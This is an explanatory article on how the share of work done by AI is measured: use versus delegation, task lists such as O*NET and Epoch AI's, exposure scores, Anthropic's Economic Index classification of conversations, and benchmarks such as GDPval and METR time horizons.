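# Measuring how much work AI systems do: delegation, automation and productivity

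## What it means to say that AI does part of the work

Measuring how much work AI systems do means finding out which tasks people hand to software such as a chatbot or coding assistant, how much of each task the software carries out, and how that affects what a worker, firm or economy produces. The tools have changed quickly. *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the change among the company's own staff. Until 2023 they wrote their code themselves, and then they began copying short snippets from a chatbot. From 2025 they used coding agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal on their own, and these could write whole files. Agents now also run code and pass hours of work to other agents.

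Companies and newspapers tend to sum up this change in a single figure, such as the share of code that AI writes or the share of work it does. That figure is hard to use alone because it could refer to any of six quantities, and one of these can be high while another is low.

### From use to value

Most measures count tasks. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a contract or fixing a bug. Suppose a developer has to repair the checkout page of an online shop. *Use* means that she opens an AI assistant at any point during the repair. *Delegation* means that she hands it all or part of the repair. The *automation level* is a rating of how much of the repair the assistant does and how closely she directs it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, proposes a scale for this in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from 0 (AI not used) to 5 (AI works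 from end to end with little or no human involvement). *Time saved* is the difference between the hours the repair takes her with the assistant and the hours it would have taken without it. *Output* is what she finishes, such as the number of working repairs in a week. *Value* is what the repairs are worth to the shop and its customers, which is a great deal if the fault stopped customers from paying and almost nothing if it was on a page that nobody visits.

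These six make a chain, and it can break at any link. Use, for a start, runs well ahead of delegation. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), 88% of organisations use AI, yet the deployment of AI agents remains in single digits across nearly all business functions. (People can also delegate without agents, by asking a chatbot for a whole letter, so the true gap is probably smaller than those two numbers suggest.)

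Delegation also comes in degrees. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that Anthropic classed 43% of Claude use as automation, in which the AI performs the task directly, and 57% as augmentation, in which the person works through the task with it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the distinction subtle and described it as the difference between fully delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth". The two categories do not measure how many hours the tasks take.

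A high automation level does not necessarily save time either. An AI system may write most of a contract, but checking every clause can take a lawyer as long as writing the contract would have. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases.

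When AI saves hours, people may use them to do more work, do better work or finish earlier, and only doing more work raises the number of finished items. The value of AI tools is a separate measure, which can't be calculated by multiplying productivity gains. Stanford HAI cites studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, and weaker or negative effects in tasks that need more judgement. It also gives an estimate that generative AI tools were worth $172 billion a year to US consumers by early 2026, with much of that value coming from tools that people often use for free.

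### Numerators and denominators

A "share of work" is a fraction, and it means little unless you know its numerator and denominator. Anthropic has published several such shares for itself within a few months. Its essay credits Claude with more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported a much lower share; according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (R&D) as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

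Both figures can be right. The first is a share of lines of code, while the second is the share of all measured R&D work in which Claude did most of the task. A model could write nearly every line of a company's code and still lead very little of the work, if people broke each job into small pieces and told it what to do with each.

News reports can make the fraction even less clear. Mint reports that more than 90% of the R&D work was at level 3 ("collaborates", with AI doing large portions under close human direction) or above, and none was at level 5. In Mint's account, the 90% includes the 26% at level 4, so level 3 alone accounts for about 64%, or a little more. But Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, which a reader might take to be separate from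 the 26%.

The choice of denominator can double a figure without anyone making a mistake. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI R&D, but about 12% of the computing power used for the part of that R&D that AI itself drove. A critic of the company could cite the lower figure and a defender the higher one.

### The comparison with no AI

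Time saved and extra output are differences between what happened with the AI and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody observes the counterfactual for the same task on the same day, so whoever is measuring has to estimate it or create it through an experiment.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the job, but Anthropic offers the case as an example of work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise". If so, Claude saved nobody any time, because the faults would otherwise have gone unrepaired, and the gain is the value of the errors it prevented.

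Researchers also have to specify which AI the baseline excludes. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, it asked them to compare their output using the model Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing regardless. They would presumably have given a lower estimate if asked to compare it with their output using the previous year's model.

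Speed-up is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speed-up on one task does not mean the whole job gets faster by the same ratio. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic account of security engineers who resolve problems three times as fast when manual scanning would have taken 10 to 15 minutes, which saves 7 to 10 minutes per problem. An engineer who handles one such problem a day would save less than an hour of a forty-hour week, or about 2%. A machine learning researcher at their workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Because he chose the tasks, that ratio cannot be applied to his whole week.

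Productivity is valued output per unit of input, usually per hour of work. The choice of input matters more as AI takes on longer jobs. Anthropic's essay describes a group of agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety, where progress was measured by how much of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents' output per hour of human labour looks very high, since people only chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The comparison per dollar is less obvious and would require knowing the researchers' pay. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which limits how much of the agents' output should count as value.

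### A worked example: an invented team of 100 hours

A hypothetical team works 100 hours a week: 50 on coding, 30 on review and meetings, and 20 on deciding what to do. After the team adopts an AI coding tool, AI writes 80% of the lines of code, and coding takes 20 hours instead of 50. Review, meetings and decisions take as long as before, so the same work now takes 70 hours.

| What the team could announce | Calculation | What the figure measures |
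|---|---|---|
| "AI writes 80% of our code" | AI's lines ÷ all lines | Who produced the text |
| "We code 2.5 times faster" | 50 ÷ 20 | Speed-up on one activity |
| "AI saves 30% of our hours" | 30 ÷ 100 | Time saved over the whole week |
| "We can produce up to 1.43 times as much" | 100 ÷ 70 | Possible output from the same hours |

All four statements are true of the same week. AI wrote 80% of the lines, but coding time fell only by a factor of 2.5, from 50 hours to 20, because somebody has to write the instructions, read the output and repair it. If hours had fallen in proportion to the lines people wrote, coding would have taken 10 hours.

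The figure of 1.43 assumes that the team spreads the freed 30 hours as before, so that each finished piece of work still gets its old amount of review and thought. It is an upper limit under that assumption. Suppose AI-written code is harder to check and review grows from 30 hours to 45. The week's work then takes 85 hours, and the most the team can reach is 100 ÷ 85, or 1.18 times its old output, although the statements about lines and coding speed have not changed by a digit. If the team goes home early, output stays where it was. (How far slow activities such as review hold back the whole is a question of bottlenecks, which economists handle with production functions.)

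None of the four figures measures the value produced. If the team was building the most useful features first, the extra ones are worth less. The team may also have used the time to drop a bad project, which would lower every count of output but leave the customers better off.

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 have the same spread. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity over quality. The median respondent in the March poll put the gain in output at around 4 times, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. As a rough calculation, four fifths of 8 is 6.4, so Claude's lines alone come to more than six times what an engineer used to merge. Most of them cannot have replaced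 lines that a person would otherwise have typed, so they are additional code, and their value depends on what the code does.

### Who wants the figures

Employers want to know whether AI tools pay for themselves and what staff should do with the time they save. Economists also ask about wages and occupations. Anthropic (2026) used the January edition of its *Economic Index*, a running study of how people use Claude, to ask whether AI makes people faster at work, which tasks it supports best and how it might change the nature of their jobs. It recorded the difficulty of the task, the skills involved, the AI's autonomy, its success and the purpose of the exchange separately, because a count of conversations measures none of them.

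*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists government decisions that depend on measuring how much of AI development is automated: what companies should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and how to set regulatory thresholds based on the actual pace of automation. The paper proposes fourteen metrics and warns that no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

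That interest comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up the making of still more capable AI. Authors differ on how strong or autonomous the feedback must be to count as recursive self-improvement.

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement would have to start with delegation inside AI companies. If AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, the successors may arrive sooner and take over still more. Toner and colleagues rank the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI among the most valuable indicators to collect. Participants in their workshop disagreed about what those indicators would mean. Some saw AI-assisted research as the early stage of the loop, while others saw it as a better tool in human hands, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. A rising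 share of delegated work is only a possible sign of the loop, because it fits both readings and measures who does the work rather than how fast AI improves.

Anyone who waits for AI's share of the work to reach 100% could also miss a substantial speed-up in AI R&D before that point. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report partly because its argument overlooked this possibility. Outsiders also see little of the evidence. Most of what they see comes from voluntary and patchy company releases, as Toner and colleagues note, and some firms may have reason to select what suits their investors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw internal material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible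 interpretations.

### The order of measurement

A careful measurer starts by listing the tasks in a job and giving each a weight. The measurer then counts how many of these tasks people delegate, usually from usage records, the logs of what people and programs asked an AI system to do. The next step is to rate how far AI automates each task and estimate the time this saves. These estimates depend on how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody has observed, so an experiment should test them by comparing people who have the AI with similar people who do not. The measurer then checks the quality and quantity of the finished output and combines the gains on single tasks into a figure for the team, the firm or the economy. It makes sense to ask whether AI is speeding up its own development only after that figure is available.

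Many published figures come from the middle of this sequence and aren't based on a list of the job's tasks. Epoch AI argues that such a list guards against "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. The list lets a reader see which parts of the job a rising number covers and which it leaves out. Readers also need it to work out what share of the job's tasks has been delegated, because a count of delegated tasks doesn't include the total.

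## Listing the tasks and weighting them

Anyone who reports the share of work that AI does must first decide which work to count. At an AI company, the total could include everything the staff do, including sales and legal work, or only research. A company could raise its reported share by leaving out the departments that use AI least. Research can also be defined more or less broadly. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) included the tasks of AI researchers and engineers but left out chip design, although better chips also speed up AI progress.

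### O\*NET and exposure scores

To list tasks across the whole economy, most researchers use O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The August 2026 release contains 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements, such as "Deliver e-mail confirmation of completed transactions and shipment" for online merchants. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), workers and occupational experts have supplied data for 912 of the occupations. The O\*NET *Task Ratings* file gives each task's importance, relevance to the job and frequency. Economists use the database to estimate how many workers AI might affect and how much it might add to growth. Other researchers use it to design tests for AI systems and to sort records of what people ask those systems to do.

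An exposure score estimates whether AI could do or speed up a task, regardless of whether anyone uses it for that. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) set out the method that many later studies follow. They asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. They labelled a task E0 if an LLM could not do this, E1 if a chatbot alone could, and E2 if it would take extra software built on the model. They chose the 50% threshold because raters could interpret it easily, but acknowledged that it was somewhat arbitrary.

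An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores:

score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Here w is the weight of a task, with all the weights adding up to 1, and b is 1 for an E1 task, 0 for an E0 task and anything from 0 to 1 for an E2 task. Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O\*NET marks as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. They reported three versions of the score, with b for E2 tasks set to 0, 0.5 or 1. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, would score 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, so only the third version puts it above one half. In the version that sets b to 0.5 for E2 tasks, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

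The raters were GPT-4, the researchers themselves, and annotators with experience reviewing OpenAI's models. Eloundou and colleagues call the subjectivity of the labels a fundamental limitation, because the annotators knew LLMs well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. On the half-credit version, the human and GPT-4 labels agreed 65.6% of the time.

The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on how much credit E2 tasks get. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings. The count was 5.5 million with no credit for E2, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle which figure is right, because the choice is about how much weight to give today to software that nobody has built yet.

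Exposure also differs from use. A worker may not use AI for an exposed task because the employer hasn't bought it or because connecting it to the company's systems costs too much. Mouchel and colleagues compared exposure with a measure of Claude use that counts a task only if it has at least 100 recorded uses and the 2023 ratings class it as exposed. Only 7.6% of the tasks qualified. People also use AI for some tasks rated unexposed. When Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate every task again, using news and research passages, 12.3% of the tasks with recorded use were rated unexposed. Most of these involved some drafting or documentation within work that was slow for other reasons, so AI could help with the writing without halving the time for the whole task.

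Exposure scores go out of date and depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that policy studies still rely on the 2023 ratings. It cites a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric, and the averages from its three models were much closer, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. Either the rubric or the choice of models could explain the closer agreement, and models that agree may still share the same mistakes.

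### A task list for AI research

O\*NET is good enough for broad questions about the economy but too coarse for measuring AI research. The nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Epoch AI notes that the first of the fifteen tasks listed for that occupation is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything an AI engineer does would fit that description. If AI took over all the debugging but none of the decisions about which experiments to run, the entry would look the same.

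In June 2026 Epoch AI published its own task list, compiled from earlier literature and brainstorming. It has six categories that follow the research cycle at a leading AI company, and over sixty tasks, each rated on the 0-to-5 automation scale. The category "Run", for example, covers training models and operating them for the public. One of its branches, monitoring runs, involves watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems and getting faulty runs back on course. Separate branches cover keeping the computer clusters healthy and keeping the service to users stable.

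Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. By that rule, spotting a sudden jump in a run's error and deciding whether to abandon the run should be separate tasks, because the decision takes much more judgement. Epoch AI also split tasks more finely where they need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about such tasks. It considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development instead, but then "writing code for experiments" would have appeared in several stages.

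Epoch AI describes the list as a first attempt. The ratings are its staff's own judgements, and it asks readers to point out tasks that it missed or described wrongly. More fundamentally, future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss completely. It is also unclear which of the tasks AI would have to take over before research sped up sharply.

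Interviews provide a partial check on the list. Owen spoke to eight AI researchers and engineers, and their descriptions of their work also fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Monitoring training runs was often repetitive and took a lot of time, while high-level planning took little time but was crucial to a project's productivity. A list that counts each of these as one task will probably understate monitoring's share of the hours and planning's share of the value.

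### Four ways to weight the same tasks

The simplest way to weight tasks is to count each one once, but the result then depends on how finely the list is divided. Weighting by hours shows where people's time goes. Weighting by wages multiplies those hours by the pay of whoever does the task, which gives the task's share of the wage bill. Weighting by value is based on how much each task contributes to the worth of the result, which is often what people most want to know and is the hardest to measure.

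A hypothetical research team works 100 hours a week on five tasks. It delegates writing experiment code and monitoring training runs to AI, and does the other three itself. The table gives the hours each task took before the team had AI. The value points are the team leader's estimates of how much each task contributes to the worth of a week's results.

| Task | Delegated? | Hours | Pay per hour | Wage cost | Value points |
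|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write experiment code | Yes | 45 | $80 | $3,600 | 15 |
| Monitor training runs | Yes | 30 | $50 | $1,500 | 5 |
| Analyse results | No | 12 | $125 | $1,500 | 25 |
| Brief colleagues | No | 5 | $120 | $600 | 10 |
| Choose the next experiment | No | 8 | $225 | $1,800 | 45 |
| **Total** | | 100 | | $9,000 | 100 |
| **Delegated share** | 2 of 5 = 40% | 75% | | 57% | 20% |

The team could truthfully say that it has delegated either 75% or 20% of its work. The 75% figure is more useful to a manager deciding how to use the staff's time, while the 20% figure is a better measure of how much the team's success depends on AI.

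The team could easily change the share by number without changing any work. If it listed four kinds of code as separate tasks, it would have eight tasks and would have delegated five of them, so the share would rise from 40% to 62.5%. The shares by hours, wages and value would stay the same.

The hours also have to come from before the team delegated work to AI, or from an estimate of how long the tasks would take without it. Otherwise, the more time AI saves, the smaller its share looks. Suppose that people now spend only 10 hours on code and 5 on monitoring because AI does the rest. If the team surveys itself today, the two delegated tasks take up 15 of its 40 hours, or about 38%.

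Researchers who study whole economies rarely have measurements of the hours spent on each task. Mouchel and colleagues use working times estimated from O\*NET survey answers about each task's relevance and frequency, while Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to estimate the time for their measure of Claude use. Frequency is a rough guide to time at best, since a daily task may take two minutes or six hours. Leaving out weights can give odd results. When Eloundou and colleagues didn't weight tasks by importance, barbers ranked as fairly highly exposed to AI, presumably because keeping records counted for as much as cutting hair.

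More data wouldn't fully solve the problem with value weights, because the five tasks in the example depend on one another. Choosing a good experiment is worth nothing if nobody writes the code, and so is writing code for a pointless experiment. Each task is in a sense responsible for the whole value, so any division into 100 points involves a judgement, and the team should say who made it.

### Tests of what AI could take over

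Giving AI systems work and judging what they produce is a more direct approach than asking raters to score task descriptions for exposure. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems this way on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and 220 of them are public. Expert graders compare the AI's deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with one that a professional made. The best models were approaching the professionals' quality in late 2025, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) put GPT-5.2 level with them by February 2026. It also noted that AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

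*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used projects from real remote work and had human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the results. Lund and colleagues report that, at publication, AI agents completed only 2.5% of the sampled tasks acceptably. Agents have improved since then, but GDPval came out in the same month, so progress in AI can't explain why it found models close to experts while *Remote Labor Index* found them failing almost everything. The difference more likely comes from the choice of work and how it was graded. GDPval gives the model a self-contained assignment, while a client's project counts only if it is complete and usable.

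METR tests AI models on software tasks and scores them by how long the tasks take people. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR hires programmers, times them on the tasks, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. The tasks range from questions that take people a few seconds to a robot-control problem that takes them about 30 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task in much less time, but it fails half the time on tasks of that length, which would be unacceptable in many jobs.

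Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR little evidence for an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

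A horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tested. On tasks where the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, Epoch AI cites horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline numbers, so a five-hour horizon could be as short as three minutes.

An AI system can pass any of these tests without being ready for the job. Lee points out that test tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, one task runs into the next, other people have to agree, and the goal may change halfway through. Even afterwards, colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the task well.

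In early 2026, a writer at Epoch AI gave AI systems three tasks from his own job. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, and the site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article and revised it after about forty comments, but the writer still thought rewriting it from scratch would be easier. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, copied an article's text into a newsletter but invented the footnotes. These are one person's judgments on three tasks he expected to be hard for AI, and he spent at most an hour on each, so they are weak evidence of how often AI would fail across his job. However, they show failures that a self-contained test could easily miss.

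The consequences of failure also matter. The agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled newsletter to more than ten thousand subscribers, while the writer watched, ready to intervene. If the agent had clicked, a test would have recorded one failed task, but an employer would also have had to correct a public mistake.

### What a task list leaves out

An AI system might pass every test on a list and still be unable to do the job, because the list may be incomplete. The same writer gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast, where staff prepare questions in advance. If Claude became better at writing the questions, the hard part would be asking good follow-ups during the conversation, which few people would have thought to list as a task.

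Task lists tend to leave out tacit work, which people do without being able to explain how, and coordination, such as noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the plan. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis would be largely invalid if a breakdown into tasks doesn't reflect how people do most of the work in an occupation. In the replication that Lund and colleagues cite, the models' scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine thinking with physical work. Lund and colleagues take this as early evidence that exposure scores are least reliable where judgement and relationships matter most.

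The measurer can check the list by comparing its total hours with the hours people work. If the listed tasks add up to 30 hours of a 40-hour week, a quarter of the work is missing. The measurer should add a line for "other work" and treat it as not delegated until there is evidence about it. Scaling the 30 hours up to 40 would be right only if AI did the same share of the unlisted work as of the listed work, which is unlikely if much of the unlisted work is coordination.

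Tasks can also disappear from a list even when the work hasn't changed. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that from release 29.0 a task needed a relevance rating of at least 25% to stay on an occupation's list, up from 10%. The new rule affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, in addition to the occupations with new ratings. Anyone comparing the share of exposed tasks before and after the release could mistake the effect of the rule for a change in the jobs.

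In other cases the work changes. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might not need to if they can pass on the results in other ways. AI also creates tasks, such as writing instructions for agents and checking their code, and some of the new tasks are worth little. O\*NET tries to track such changes, and its August 2026 release includes 338 "emerging tasks", which are new or revised task statements that it proposes for future surveys. But it updates only some occupations at a time, and nobody can propose a task until it exists.

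In the five-task example, suppose that briefing colleagues becomes unnecessary because everyone can read the agents' logs. If the team leaves briefing on the list as a task it hasn't delegated, the share by number is still 2 of 5, or 40%. If it drops briefing, the share is 2 of 4, or 50%. If it counts briefing as automated, the share is 3 of 5, or 60%. If it drops briefing but adds two new tasks, writing instructions and checking code, the share is 2 of 6, or 33%. To compare one year with the next, the team should keep the old list fixed and report the vanished and new tasks separately, with the hours they took or now take.

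## Counting delegated work in usage records

AI companies' usage records give a fuller account of the tasks people delegate than surveys do, because people forget what they used AI for and rarely describe it in detail. The records also contain medical worries, trade secrets and unpublished code, and they grow by millions of messages a day. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have AI models read the conversations and give researchers only the totals.

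### From a private conversation to a published figure

Anthropic's system for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *Clio*. The company used it to build its Economic Index. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first report for the Index, shows how private chats are counted to produce percentages.

The sample was a million conversations from one week in December 2024, all from Free and Pro accounts on the chat website Claude.ai, with business customers excluded. A model then read each conversation and answered set questions about it. Simple software can count the turns in a conversation, but judging what the person wanted takes a model. Clio instructs that model to leave private details out of its answers.

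Handa and colleagues then matched each conversation to an O\*NET task. A model first screened out conversations unrelated to any occupation. The list of tasks was too long for one prompt, so they had Claude arrange it as a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top, then 474 narrower ones, then 19,530 O\*NET tasks. For each conversation, Claude chose the best broad category, then the best narrower one within it, then a single task. For a request to repair a crashing script, Claude might choose information technology, then programming and debugging, then modifying software to correct errors. If several occupations shared a task, each got an equal fraction of the conversation.

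Clio can also group conversations without a ready-made list, which helps find work missing from O\*NET. It turns a short summary of each conversation into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then puts summaries with similar numbers into the same cluster. A model gives each cluster a title and sorts the clusters into larger categories.

Small groups of conversations could identify people, so Clio discards them. Handa and colleagues dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems of this kind, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would remove. Finally, a model checks the cluster summaries and deletes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters from a test on 5,000 conversations.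 Discarding small groups also removes rare work from the statistics, even when that work is very important.

To test how accurate the labels are, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. For the Economic Index, researchers checked 150 real conversations by hand and judged the O\*NET task acceptable in 86% of them. They could read these conversations only because the users had sent them in as feedback, and people who send feedback may not be typical.

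### Five patterns and two labels

The Economic Index also classifies how the person and Claude worked together, using five patterns that Anthropic groups under the labels automation and augmentation. The examples here are invented.

| Pattern | What happens | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The person hands over a task, with little exchange | "Turn these notes into a two-page report" | Automation |
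| Feedback loop | Claude does the task while the person reports back what happened | "Fix this formula", then "Now it gives another error" | Automation |
| Task iteration | The person and Claude refine the work together | "Draft the report", then "Add last year's sales" | Augmentation |
| Learning | The person asks for information or an explanation | "What is a moving average?" | Augmentation |
| Validation | The person asks Claude to check finished work | "Are my totals right?" | Augmentation |

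When raters checked another 150 classifications by hand, they agreed with Claude's choice of pattern 90.7% of the time. But task iteration, which counts as augmentation, can be hard to distinguish from a feedback loop, which counts as automation. Handa and colleagues class it as task iteration when someone asks for a marketing strategy and then for some metrics to be added. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic describes what seems to be the same kind of exchange, in which someone asks for edits to an email and then for a more casual tone, but classes it as a feedback loop.

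Automation in this sense also differs from autonomy. Anthropic (2026), in the January edition, gives the example of translating a paragraph into French. The person hands over the whole task, so the conversation counts as automation, but Claude has few decisions to make. A rising automation share could therefore come from more translation requests or from people trusting Claude with harder work.

### The automation share from 2025 to 2026

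Anthropic first reported the February 2025 split as 43% automation and 57% augmentation, then restated it as 41% and 56%, with the rest fitting none of the five patterns. In later editions, it changed the classifier, the sample and the products covered.

| Conversations from | Automation on Claude.ai | Automation in the API | What makes comparison difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 43%, restated as 41% | Not covered | Free and Pro accounts only |
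| August 2025 | 49% | 77% | New classifier; the old one gives 45% on Claude.ai |
| November 2025 | 45% | About three-quarters | Another new classifier; sample includes Max accounts |
| February 2026 | Augmentation up slightly | Down sharply | More casual users; more Claude Code traffic in the API |
| Spring 2026 | No overall share in the main text | No overall share in the main text | Continuous sampling; chat combined with the agent product Cowork |

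The API, or application programming interface, lets a company's software send requests to Claude directly, without anyone typing into the chat website.

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time. The share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39%. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the models had improved, that users had learned to trust them, or that the users themselves had changed. Automation's share rose eight points, from a restated 41% to 49%, but the classifier had also changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues ran the older model on the same August conversations, it classified 45% as automation, so as much as half of the rise may have come from the change of classifier.

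Three months later, automation had fallen four points, back to 45%, and directive conversations had fallen to 32%, although Claude had not become less capable. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But it had also switched to Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier, and the two classifiers' automation figures for August also differed by four points.

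Automation made up between about two fifths and half of Claude.ai conversations in each of these three samples. Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation because 45% is higher than 41%, but this is weak evidence, since that gap is also four points.

The higher share of delegated work in the API is easier to believe, since businesses build software on Claude so that nobody has to chat with it. But part of the difference comes from the format of the records. Claude.ai conversations can run to many turns, while each API record contains one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If a program sends a draft back five times for changes, the sample may contain only one of those requests, and it may look like a complete instruction.

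In February 2026, by contrast, API automation fell sharply, according to the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), although the edition's introduction described the rise in augmentation there as slight. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a coding job into many smaller requests, each with its own task label. The automation share could therefore have fallen because the software changed how it splits up work, even if people were delegating as much as before.

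The mix of people and tasks on Claude.ai changed too. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%, partly because of winter holidays, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API. Nearly all feedback loops in the first report were about coding, so this move would tend to lower automation on the website.

Records from a single product can show delegation falling when it is rising overall. Suppose a chat website has 100 conversations, 40 about coding and 60 about other things. People automate 60% of the coding conversations and 40% of the others, so 48% are automated in total. Then half of the coding conversations move to a separate agent that automates all of them, while the rates on the website stay the same. The website now has 36 automated conversations out of 80, or 45%, but the total across both products has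 risen to 56 out of 100.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic switched from one-week samples to sampling some conversations every day. It also rated how much users left Claude to decide in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About a third of the difference came from a different mix of outputs, and the rest came from people delegating more when they used Claude Code for the same kinds of task. To produce a blog post, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt.

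Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among sessions that used Sonnet models, so its users' more frequent choice of the strongest models does not seem to fully explain the gap. This suggests that the product itself affects how much people delegate, although people who choose a coding agent may already be more willing to delegate.

### Other ways to classify the same exchange

OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT use sorts messages into three categories. *Asking* covers requests for information or advice, *doing* covers requests for ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code, and *expressing* covers messages that do neither. Doing is the closest to delegation, but it is broader than Anthropic's automation category. Someone who asks for a letter and then for six rounds of changes has sent seven messages that count as doing. Anthropic's classifier would treat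 them as one conversation and might well label it task iteration, which is a form of augmentation.

Microsoft's 2025 study of Copilot conversations, by Tomlinson and colleagues, separates the user's goal from the AI's action. If someone asks how to replace a tap washer, the user's goal is to repair plumbing and the AI's action is to explain how. A scheme with only one label might count this as a plumber's task done with AI, even though the AI only explained the repair. The AI's action is a better measure of what the user delegated, while the goal shows which jobs the help is for.

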